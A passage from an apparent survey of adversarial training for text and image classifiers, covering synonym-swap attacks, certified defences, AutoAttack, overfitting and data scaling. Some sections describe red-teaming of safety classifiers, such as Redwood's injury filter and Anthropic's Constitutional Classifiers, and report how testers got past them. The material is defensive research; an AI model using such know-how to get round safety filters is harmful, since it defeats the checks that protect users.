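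That is still about six seconds per review, which is far too slow to attack every batch. A2T generates its examples once before each adversarial pass through the training data, and only for 20% of the texts. Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so each adversarial pass needs 4,000 altered reviews, or nearly seven hours of attacking at the speed of their timing test. They trained for one ordinary pass and three adversarial ones. Of the shares they tried, including larger ones, 20% gave the most robust classifier.

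The table gives their results for BERT, in percent. Attack success is the success rate of A2T's own attack, rerun against each classifier. The last column gives results for a variant that takes replacement words from a language model instead of a list of synonyms.

| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Clean accuracy, language-model variant |
|---|---|---|---|
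| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 93.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.9 → 13.2 | 85.4 → 85.6 | 83.8 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 25.4 → 11.5 | 96.3 → 96.7 | 95.9 |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 90.3 → 90.2 | 87.9 |

If the attacker tries only reviews that the classifier gets right, the IMDB figures correspond to a robust accuracy of about 54% before adversarial training and 82% after. The attack's success rates are low even before this training because Yoo and Qi applied strict rules about which swaps count, as Morris and colleagues had advised.

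The variant that used a language model lowered clean accuracy on all four datasets. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of its swaps change the meaning, so the classifier trains on wrong labels. Consistent with this, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people did little better than guessing when they labelled texts from two such attacks.

A2T's examples also go out of date between passes, and testing on old examples can overstate a classifier's robustness. After training, the IMDB classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of a set of TextFooler reviews that had fooled the original classifier. But when TextFooler attacked the new classifier directly, it still succeeded 66.0% of the time, down from 85.0%.

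Others have tried the same approach with different attacks. Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly generated trigger phrases, added them to the training texts and retrained a sentiment classifier, which raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%. Wang and colleagues enlarged the SST-2 training set with up to four attacked copies of every sentence. Robustness improved at first but levelled off once the set was four or five times its original size.

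Their own method, PuRe, uses no adversarial examples. It removes from each text's word vectors the direction along which they vary most. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 30.4%, well above that of any adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. The attacks were standard ones that were not adapted to PuRe, and PuRe's calculation involves some randomness, so an adaptive attack might well lower that figure.

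### Covering every synonym at once

An attack tries only a tiny share of the possible word swaps. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed each word up to eight synonyms and found that a typical IMDB review had about 10³¹ versions. They used interval bound propagation, a form of certified training, instead of searching through those versions.

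They begin with the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. For each coordinate they note the lowest and highest value in the group, which defines a box containing every allowed choice. They then carry these ranges through the network, working out the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. At the end they have an upper limit, U, on the loss. If the correct label wins even in the worst case the ranges permit, no combination of synonyms can change the answer. The training objective mixes the ordinary loss with this limit:

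$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\kappa)\,L_\theta(x,y)+\kappa\,U_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Training starts with κ at zero and the boxes shrunk to single points, then gradually increases κ and the size of the boxes. Each update takes a pass that tracks two numbers per unit instead of one, with no search, although multiplying two ranges takes four multiplications. Under an attack that searched for harmful synonyms, an ordinary classifier was 8% accurate on IMDB and 41% on SNLI. Jia and colleagues reached 75% on both, while adding altered texts to the training data gave 35% and 71%.

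The method's weakness is that its limits can be very loose. Suppose two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but the calculation treats the units as independent and returns a range from −1 to 1. If every later layer also doubled the range, it would be 4,096 wide after 12 layers, the depth of the standard BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to use on BERT. It proposes a different method, which certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

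The boxes are also larger than they need to be. With only two synonyms whose embeddings differ in every one of 300 coordinates, the box has 2³⁰⁰ corners, and only two of them are words. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, used the convex hull, which is the smallest region without gaps or dents that contains all the synonyms. Every point in it is a weighted average of their embeddings:

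$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1$$

Here sᵢⱼ is the j-th allowed choice for the i-th word, including the word itself, and v gives its embedding. One such point might be 60% "film", 30% "movie" and 10% "picture". Because the weights w vary continuously, the attack can follow a gradient. The method, called ASCC, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

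$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L_\theta(x,y)+\max_{w}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(v)\,\|\,p_\theta(\hat v)\big)-\alpha H(w)\Big)\Big]$$

The KL term rewards the attack for changing the network's predictions, as in TRADES. H is the average entropy of the weights, which is zero when each word's weight falls entirely on one choice and largest when the weight is spread evenly. Penalising this entropy pushes the attack towards real words rather than blends. One network's accuracy under PWWS, a greedy synonym attack, was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7% with the standard penalty.

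The search takes ten gradient steps per update. Training a small network on a single graphics card took about two hours for IMDB and 12 to 15 hours for SNLI. Dong and colleagues compared several methods on LSTMs, which read a text word by word and are much smaller than BERT. The figures are percent accuracy on IMDB. The genetic attack is Alzantot and Sharma's.

| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | PWWS |
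|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Embeddings moved within a ball, after Miyato and colleagues | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 |
| Word swaps chosen by gradient, after *HotFlip* | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 |
| Interval bounds, after Jia and colleagues | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 |
| ASCC | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 |

These results support the geometric argument. Training within a small ball gives little protection against real synonyms, even though it started from the same network and used gradients in the same way. Training within the boxes protects much better but lowers clean accuracy by nearly 12 points. ASCC lowers it by six points here. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy further, from 92.2% to 77.5%.

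Much of ASCC's protection comes from the embeddings it learns. Dong and colleagues froze these embeddings and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. It had 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% for the same network with standard embeddings. This is probably because ASCC moves the embeddings of synonyms closer together, so swapping one synonym for another hardly changes the network's input.

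Another certified method, *SAFER* (2020), works with any classifier, including BERT. It applies randomised smoothing to words. The classifier labels many copies of a text, which differ in randomly chosen synonyms instead of random noise, and the most common label becomes the answer. From the synonym lists, the developer can calculate q, the largest amount by which any allowed substitution could change the share of copies given a particular label. If q is 10 percentage points and "positive" leads by 65% to 35%, the worst case is 55% to 45%, so the answer is certain to remain "positive". This method avoids the inner search.

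All of these methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's word list, which inflates their results. In the tests by Dong and colleagues and by Jia and colleagues, the attacker picked words from the same lists that the defender had trained on. Wang and colleagues point out that a real defender usually does not know the attacker's list. *SAFER*'s guarantee covers only its own synonyms. When TextFooler attacked a BERT classifier defended with *SAFER* on SST-2, accuracy was 7.6%, barely above the 6.3% of an undefended one.

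### Attacks written by people

People can write attacks that aren't limited to a preset list of changes, and they can judge whether the label is still correct. The classifier is then trained with the ordinary loss on a larger dataset, so each update takes no more computation than usual, but writing and checking the examples takes human labour.

*Adversarial NLI*, which Yixin Nie and colleagues released in 2019, applied this approach to the task that SNLI tests. Writers received a passage and a target label and wrote a sentence that fitted the label but fooled a current model. Other people then checked the label. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had the writers attack it. Training on the collected data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the new test questions from roughly a third, about what guessing would achieve, to a little over half.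 The starting figure is low partly because most of the questions had been chosen for fooling similar models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used human attackers to try to make a classifier's failures extremely rare. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to filter a language model that continues short stories. The classifier had to block any continuation in which a character is newly injured. The threat model set no limit on how much text an attacker could change. Attackers could write any story, provided that readers agreed it contained an injury and the classifier scored the chance of injury below 5%.

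The starting classifier, a version of DeBERTa (a model related to BERT), learned from 166,210 labelled story excerpts. Contractors then attacked it in three rounds, and after each the researchers retrained it with the new data:

1. Contractors wrote stories by hand, giving 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers kept those that still got past the classifier. This gave 12,514 examples.
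3. Contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave 4,904 examples.

People labelled all of this data, so the altered texts did not keep outdated labels. They found an injury in only 21% of the paraphrases, compared with 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites.

Ziegler and colleagues measured robustness by how long a contractor needed for one successful attack. Without the tool, this time rose from 20 minutes against the starting classifier to 44 minutes against the final one, and with the tool it rose from 13 to 26 minutes. At 13 minutes each, contractors would need about 650 hours to write the roughly 3,000 tool-assisted rewrites that contained an injury.

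In use, the filter was much stricter than during the attacks. It blocked any continuation that scored above about 0.2%, which meant rejecting around a quarter of the harmless ones. This mattered little because the story generator could try again, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Rejecting that many harmless answers would be harder to accept in a system that has to answer a particular question.

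The project did not reach its goal. Contractors could still defeat the final classifier in less than half an hour, although the injuries they got past it were milder and more often implied than stated. The researchers also measured the gains against the kinds of attack used in training. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. A count that small is consistent with a true failure rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test could not have detected a drop in the rare failures that the researchers cared about most.

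### Larger models and the balance of compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Nikolaus Howe and colleagues tested whether larger language models, which are better at most tasks, also make more robust classifiers. The models had from millions to billions of parameters and were adapted to tasks such as spam detection and sentiment classification. Without adversarial training, the larger models were not consistently harder to fool.

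Adversarial training helped models of every size. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same level of robustness, but each example took more computation to process, so they needed more computation in total. The attack success rate rose smoothly with the computation used in the attack, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. Howe and colleagues found that the attacker gained more than the defender from extra computation for all the models they studied. The gap seemed to narrow as models grew, and by extending this trend beyond the models they tested, they suggest that the defender might eventually have the advantage with very large models.

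### Classifiers trained on generated attacks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025) guard a chatbot by screening what users ask and what the model answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of rules for which content is allowed or forbidden. A language model generated requests and answers of both kinds, then translated and rephrased them, sometimes in the style of known attacks. The classifiers learned from this synthetic data.

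In more than 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version of the system, no tester found a single method that extracted detailed answers to most of the forbidden test questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version reduced the success rate of 10,000 automated attacks that Anthropic generated from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased refusals in normal use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the system by 23.7%. Because the attacks were automated, the 4.4% is not evidence of what determined people could do. In a public trial soon afterwards, a few participants got past every stage.

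A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A lightweight check screens all exchanges and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation. Anthropic reports that this takes about one-fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on every exchange, with a refusal rate of 0.05% in normal use.

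Training on generated attacks differs from the min-max loop of adversarial training, because the developer does not search for the most damaging change after each update. Generated data come from a separate model that follows instructions and need not react to the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier lowers its average loss over those attacks, and this average takes the place of the inner maximum:

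$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_\theta(a(x),\,y)\big] $$

Here 𝒜 is the range of attacks that the generator produces, and a is one of them. If the classifier always fails on a kind of attack that makes up one in 1,000 generated examples, its error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so training gains little from correcting the fault. A min-max loop that found this attack would use it on every example where it worked.

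Generated data also have advantages. The label comes from the rule used to generate the text, so it does not depend on whether an edit preserved the meaning, although the generator can misapply the rule. As in the ensemble training of Tramèr and colleagues, the classifier cannot weaken the attacks by distorting its own gradients. The generator can also write entirely new requests in many languages and styles, which synonym substitution cannot produce. Human testers partly replace the inner search because they adapt to the classifier they are testing, but developers can retrain on their findings only every few weeks or months, not after every batch.

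## Cheaper training, overfitting and a common test for images, 2019 to 2026

By 2018 PGD training was the image defence that had best survived testing, but it was slow. From 2019 researchers found versions that needed much less computation. They also found two ways a network can lose its robustness partway through training, and began to compare defences using a common set of attacks.

### What a training step costs

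Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured the cost in forward passes, where one forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, plus a backward pass that computes the gradients and takes about twice as much computation, for a total of three. A backward pass that computes only the input gradient takes about as much as one forward pass. They then counted the work in one step of TRADES with a ten-step attack:

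| Part of the training step | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean images, for the attack to compare with | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and an input gradient | 20 |
| Predictions on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass through both sets of predictions | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

This is nine times the compute of an ordinary step, so a one-day training run would take nine days. Plain PGD training with ten steps has no clean term, so it takes 23 forward passes by the same count, and FGSM training takes five.

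### "Free" training

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, reused the attack's gradient calculations to train the weights, as FreeLB does for text, but updated the weights at every step of the attack. Their method runs one forward and one backward pass on a batch of attacked images, then updates both the weights and the attack:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_\theta(x+\delta,y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L_\theta(x+\delta,y)),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

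Here η is the size of the weight update, and clipping keeps the change δ within the budget. The method repeats this m times on each batch before moving to the next, so that the attack can build up over several steps. To keep total computation the same as in ordinary training, the developer makes m times fewer passes through the data.

The change δ carries over from one batch to the next, even though the pictures are different. This can work because some changes fool a network on many different pictures. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast training, gives this as part of the basis for the method.

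With m = 8, a wide network had a clean accuracy of 86.0% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy between 46% and 47% under each of four attacks. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had reached 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports almost the same figures for free training on a similar network, 85.9% and 46.1%. With m = 2, the attack had too little time to build up, and robust accuracy was only about 34%. Raising m to 10 lowered clean accuracy to 83.9% without improving robustness, because the network trained on each batch more times and made fewer passes through the training set. Researchers still use free training, for instance to produce the robust networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

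### One step from a random start

Free training was not fast enough for Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*. It needed more than ten hours for CIFAR-10 and two days for ImageNet, where ordinary training takes minutes and hours. They suspected that free training worked mainly because each attack began from a leftover change and not from the clean picture. If so, a random starting point might do just as well, and the repeated batches would be unnecessary. They went back to FGSM and added one:

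$$\delta = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L_\theta(x+\eta,\,y))\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{U}[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]$$

In this formula, η is the random start, drawn from the whole allowed range separately for each pixel value, α is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the budget.

The random start that Tramèr and colleagues tried in 2017 had not protected their network against PGD. Each of their two steps changed a pixel by exactly half the budget, so with a budget of 8 brightness levels, every pixel ended up 8 levels darker, unchanged or 8 levels brighter. In the version by Wong and colleagues, a pixel with a brightness of 100 might start at 95 and move to 103, or start at 104 and stop at the limit of 108. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the resulting networks as comparable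 to PGD-trained ones, even under strong attacks. These networks trained on changes of every size up to 8 levels, which may explain part of the difference from the 2017 result.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also described how one-step training fails. The network at first becomes more robust to every attack. Then, often within a single pass through the data, its accuracy against multi-step attacks drops towards zero. Its accuracy on clean pictures and against one-step attacks stays high, so a developer who tests it only with the attack used in training will not notice the failure. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It is the same gradient masking seen in 2017, but training curves now showed that it could begin suddenly, after a period of real progress.

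A random start makes the collapse less likely, but it still occurs at larger budgets. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with four one-step methods and tested it with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. N-FGSM (de Jorge and colleagues, 2022) draws its random start from a range wider than the budget and does not move the result back inside the budget. The last column shows ℓp-FGSM, Mehouachi and Jabari's own method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

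| Budget | FGSM | FGSM with a random start | N-FGSM | ℓp-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.9 / 61.6 | 86.6 / 54.9 | 86.3 / 59.8 | 85.7 / 62.1 |
| 8/255 | 84.89 / 0.00 | 80.14 / 35.77 | 74.73 / 41.65 | 79.81 / 42.43 |
| 12/255 | 80.2 / 0.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 30.2 | 71.1 / 32.1 |
| 16/255 | 74.6 / 0.0 | 69.2 / 0.0 | 52.9 / 22.5 | 58.4 / 25.9 |

Plain FGSM training is among the best methods at 4/255, but at 8/255 it produces a network that fails on every attacked picture, despite being the most accurate on clean ones. The same thing happened on ImageNet, where an FGSM-trained network had a robust accuracy of 25.86% at 4/255 but 0.08% at 6/255, slightly worse than guessing among 1,000 labels.

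The 35.77% for a random start is uncertain. In another of Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments, with the same network design, budget and number of passes through the data, the random-start method scored 0.00% against 50 steps of PGD. A network that fails completely against PGD could not withstand AutoAttack on a third of the pictures, so the two figures must come from different training runs, one of which collapsed. At 8/255, it seems that small differences in training can determine whether the method collapses.

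### Why one-step training collapses

Mehouachi and Jabari began with the observation that training collapses with ℓ∞ changes but not with ℓ2 changes. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, including those with almost no effect on the loss. This makes sense if the effect is spread evenly over the picture, but much less if a few pixels account for most of it. They measure this with a participation ratio, borrowed from quantum physics, where g is the input gradient and d the number of pixel values:

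$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

The ℓ1 norm, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values. The participation ratio, PR₁, is roughly the number of pixel values that matter, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture matter equally, PR₁ is 3,072 and the gradient and the step point in the same direction. If about 31 values account for nearly all of the gradient, cos θ is about 0.1, and FGSM takes a large step almost at right angles to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A multi-step attack can find the weaknesses that this step misses. In the reported training runs, PR₁ fell sharply just as the collapse began.

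Their remedy changes how far each pixel moves:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

This is the best single step within a limit on the ℓp norm, which is the ℓ2 norm at p = 2. As p grows, the norm approaches ℓ∞ and the step approaches the FGSM step. At p = 3, a pixel with a hundredth of another's gradient moves a tenth as far. No fixed p worked well everywhere. Training tended to collapse at values of 32 or more, and was stable at 2 or 4 but gave weak robustness. The method therefore chooses p for each image, using a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated. Training takes only about 2% longer than with FGSM.

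Lowering p also makes the attack smaller, which complicates the explanation. At 8/255, an FGSM step on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, while the p = 2 step has a norm of 0.03. Since FGSM training is stable with small budgets, the smaller step might prevent the collapse by itself. A drop in the participation ratio when training collapses could also be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

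Mehouachi and Jabari provide better evidence that the remedy works with a test that changed only the step in an improved training recipe. With the FGSM step, one run in three collapsed, and its accuracy against PGD fell from 47% to 16% at the 37th pass through the data. None of the runs with the ℓp step collapsed. Without the other improvements, though, ℓp-FGSM collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, when they kept the setting chosen for CIFAR-10.

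Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, connects the collapse with "abnormal" adversarial examples, which work against the goal of the attack, and finds that suppressing them can prevent it. Lin also argues that the network learns shortcuts that defeat the training attack without becoming robust. GradAlign, from 2020, penalises a network when its gradients at neighbouring points differ. This targets the distortion of the loss surface directly but takes nearly three times as long as FGSM training. These accounts are compatible, because a network with a distorted loss surface could also produce abnormal examples and rely on shortcuts.

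### Robust overfitting

In multi-step training, overfitting develops more slowly. In ordinary training, developers usually run large networks for as long as they can, and this does little harm to accuracy on new pictures. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the network keeps improving on attacked versions of its training pictures but gets worse on attacked pictures it has not seen. They observed this robust overfitting on four image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

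In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to resist one kind of attack but fails against a stronger attack on the same training images. In robust overfitting, the attack is strong throughout training, but the network fails to generalise what it has learned to new images. Its robustness on those images declines gradually, and much of it remains. Lin finds that in both cases the network memorises particular training patterns too closely.

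The simplest remedy is early stopping. The developer sets some pictures aside, attacks them regularly during training, and keeps the version of the network that classified them best under attack. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the recent methods that claimed to improve on PGD training. They also tried several other standard remedies for overfitting, but none alone did significantly better.

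The way researchers had compared methods helps explain this result. Suppose plain PGD training peaks at 52% robust accuracy and falls to 46% by the end of the run, while a new method finishes at 51%. Comparing the final networks shows a gain of five points, but plain training stopped at its peak would have beaten the new method by one point. The new method may have only slowed the overfitting, or its inventors may have stopped it at a better time.

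*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that some large networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, provided the categories are well separated and the data and budget meet certain conditions. Robust overfitting is therefore not inevitable, although some gap between performance on the training data and on new data is. The proof constructs these networks directly, so it does not show that training would find one.

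Weight averaging is a later remedy that costs almost nothing. Alongside the network in training, the developer keeps a second copy whose weights are a running average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With τ = 0.9995, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. The developer uses the averaged copy as the finished network. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) report that averaging raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%. It added about 1% to the training time. They selected the best version of each network using held-out images, so the gain was in addition to any benefit from early stopping.

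### AutoAttack

Even a carefully chosen PGD test depends on its settings. A step size that suits one network may be poor for another, and an inventor has little reason to keep looking for settings that make a defence look worse. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, removed that choice. AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every network, dataset and norm:

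- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the ordinary classification loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a loss based on the differences between logits.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradients.

The second loss addresses the weakness behind defensive distillation, where very large logits made the gradient round to zero. For the correct label y, and with the logits sorted so that z₍₁₎ is the largest, it is

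$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If a network multiplies all its logits by 100, the numerator and denominator of the loss grow by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. Square Attack provides a different check because it doesn't use gradients, so a defence that only disrupts gradients does not stop it.

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. If two attacks each fool a network on 50 of 100 pictures, and 45 of those pictures are the same, together they fool it on 55. Croce and Hein also found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain networks, but they found no network on which all four did.

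Almost all the published defences tested with AutoAttack had lower robust accuracy than their inventors had reported. Testing with PGD can still overstate robustness. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, SSAT, a one-step method, had 51.46% accuracy against 50 steps of PGD but only 38.33% against AutoAttack.

### RobustBench and a fairer comparison

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that began in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their AutoAttack accuracy under fixed ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. It admits only networks that have usable gradients with respect to their input, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation on the image before classifying it. These rules exclude the three kinds of design that Athalye and colleagues found to block gradients in 2018, because a fixed suite of attacks could easily overestimate their robustness. The rules also exclude defences that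 use randomness legitimately, so a defence's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it fails.

By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's AutoAttack accuracy beside its accuracy under the strongest evaluation so far, and the second figure can be lower.

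The leaderboard ranks networks by robustness, but this doesn't establish which training method is best. Pan and Yao object that its entries differ in network design, length of training and amount of artificial training data, so a new record may have little to do with the new training method. For their benchmark, they trained the same network with more than twenty methods, using the same schedule and no extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

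| Method | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 54.2 | 50.5 | 117 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 54.6 | 50.1 | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 43 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 53.1 | 47.8 | 32 |
| Free training | 75.2 | 48.8 | 44.3 | 33 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.4 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 116 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 32 |
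| FGSM | 69.2 | 42.5 | 37.3 | 33 |

NuAT and LIET are one-step methods that also reward the network for giving similar answers to slightly altered versions of each picture. LIET removes information about the correct label during training, which recalls the label leaking of 2016. Pan and Yao, who also helped invent LIET, conclude that one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. However, one-step methods clearly surpass it only when PGD training does not use weight averaging. When it does, the best one-step methods come within half a point of it on CIFAR-10 in less than half the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, LIET is ahead by 0.1 points, which is within the variation between runs.

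FGSM scores 37.3% here, although it scored zero in Mehouachi and Jabari's tests. The benchmark saves the version of each network that did best against PGD on the reserved pictures, so it probably saved the FGSM network before any collapse. Some methods are still unreliable. The AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, and NuAT, second in the table, fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, below plain FGSM. Under the same protocol, ℓp-FGSM scored 46.8% on CIFAR-10, a point below N-FGSM, though it was slightly ahead in Mehouachi and Jabari's earlier test. Adding a noisy start and a consistency term raised its score to 49.6%.

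### Fitting a defence to the test

LIET beats averaged PGD training by nearly two points under PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. AutoAttack generally lowers accuracy more for the one-step methods in the table than for PGD training. A network can evidently become better at resisting PGD than at resisting attacks in general, even if no one intends it.

The same could happen with AutoAttack now that researchers rank defences by it. A team that tries dozens of variants and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score may be selecting partly for weaknesses in AutoAttack's four attacks. Some evidence suggests this has not distorted the one-step results much. Pan and Yao also ran a separate attack, CR, which gave accuracies on CIFAR-10 within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's for every method but one. But CR, like AutoAttack, is a standard attack that nobody adapted to the individual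 defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* proposes searching automatically for better combinations of attacks, but it builds them from the same kinds of attack as AutoAttack.

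## More data and larger image models, 2018 to 2026

Robust overfitting suggests that adversarially trained networks have too few training examples. Since 2019, much of the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has come from more training images and larger networks. The most robust networks of 2024 and 2025 were still trained with the TRADES loss and ten steps of PGD.

### Why robust learning may need more examples

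Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide network that, under attack, correctly labelled nearly all its CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% of the test images. It correctly labelled about 87% of clean test images, so most of the drop from training to test was a loss of robustness.

To explain the gap, they analysed a made-up task with two labels. Pictures with one label average to a fixed pattern, pictures with the other label average to its reverse, and every picture has random noise added. Suppose a picture has 10,000 values, each averaging +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses one training example as its weights is right more than 99.9% of the time, because each weight is mostly noise but the errors cancel out over 10,000 values.

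The errors in the weights do not cancel out under attack. An attacker who can change each value by 0.25 moves every one against the sign of its weight, so noisy weights let the attack shift the score further, and accuracy drops to about half. If the classifier averages 25 examples instead, the noise in its weights falls from 5 to 1. The same attack then shifts the score less than a third as far and almost never succeeds.

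Schmidt and colleagues proved that, when one example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, the number n needed for good robust accuracy lies between two limits:

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Here d is the number of values in a picture, ε is the attacker's budget (up to a quarter of the typical pattern value, and not vanishingly small), and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses. With too few examples, even the best possible guess at the pattern is so faint that the attacker can subtract all of it from a picture within the budget. The training examples then don't help to tell the two labels apart.

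In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, more data could not help because accuracy and robustness conflicted. In the task Schmidt and colleagues studied, a classifier can have both, and training on enough examples will produce one. Neither proof shows which task photographs resemble, so experiments are needed to find out. Schmidt and colleagues found that as they added training images from SVHN, a collection of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

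In a version of the task with only black and white values, which resembles MNIST, one training example is again enough if the inputs are rounded to black or white. Building brightness thresholds into a network greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits it needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Unlabelled images

Labelled images are expensive, but a network can be trained to give consistent answers under attack on images without labels. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used this in robust self-training, the method mentioned earlier as a way to recover clean accuracy. An ordinary network labels the unlabelled images, and a new network then trains with TRADES on these and the original labelled images.

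The ordinary network is about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10, so most of its labels should be right. The extra pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR-10's pictures. A classifier picked the 50,000 pictures most likely to belong to each of the ten categories, and the researchers removed any that closely resembled a test picture.

With these 500,000 pictures, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 55.4% for TRADES alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy but no robustness, so the extra data improved robustness only when training included attacks on it. Two popular ways of making varied copies of the labelled pictures brought essentially no improvement.

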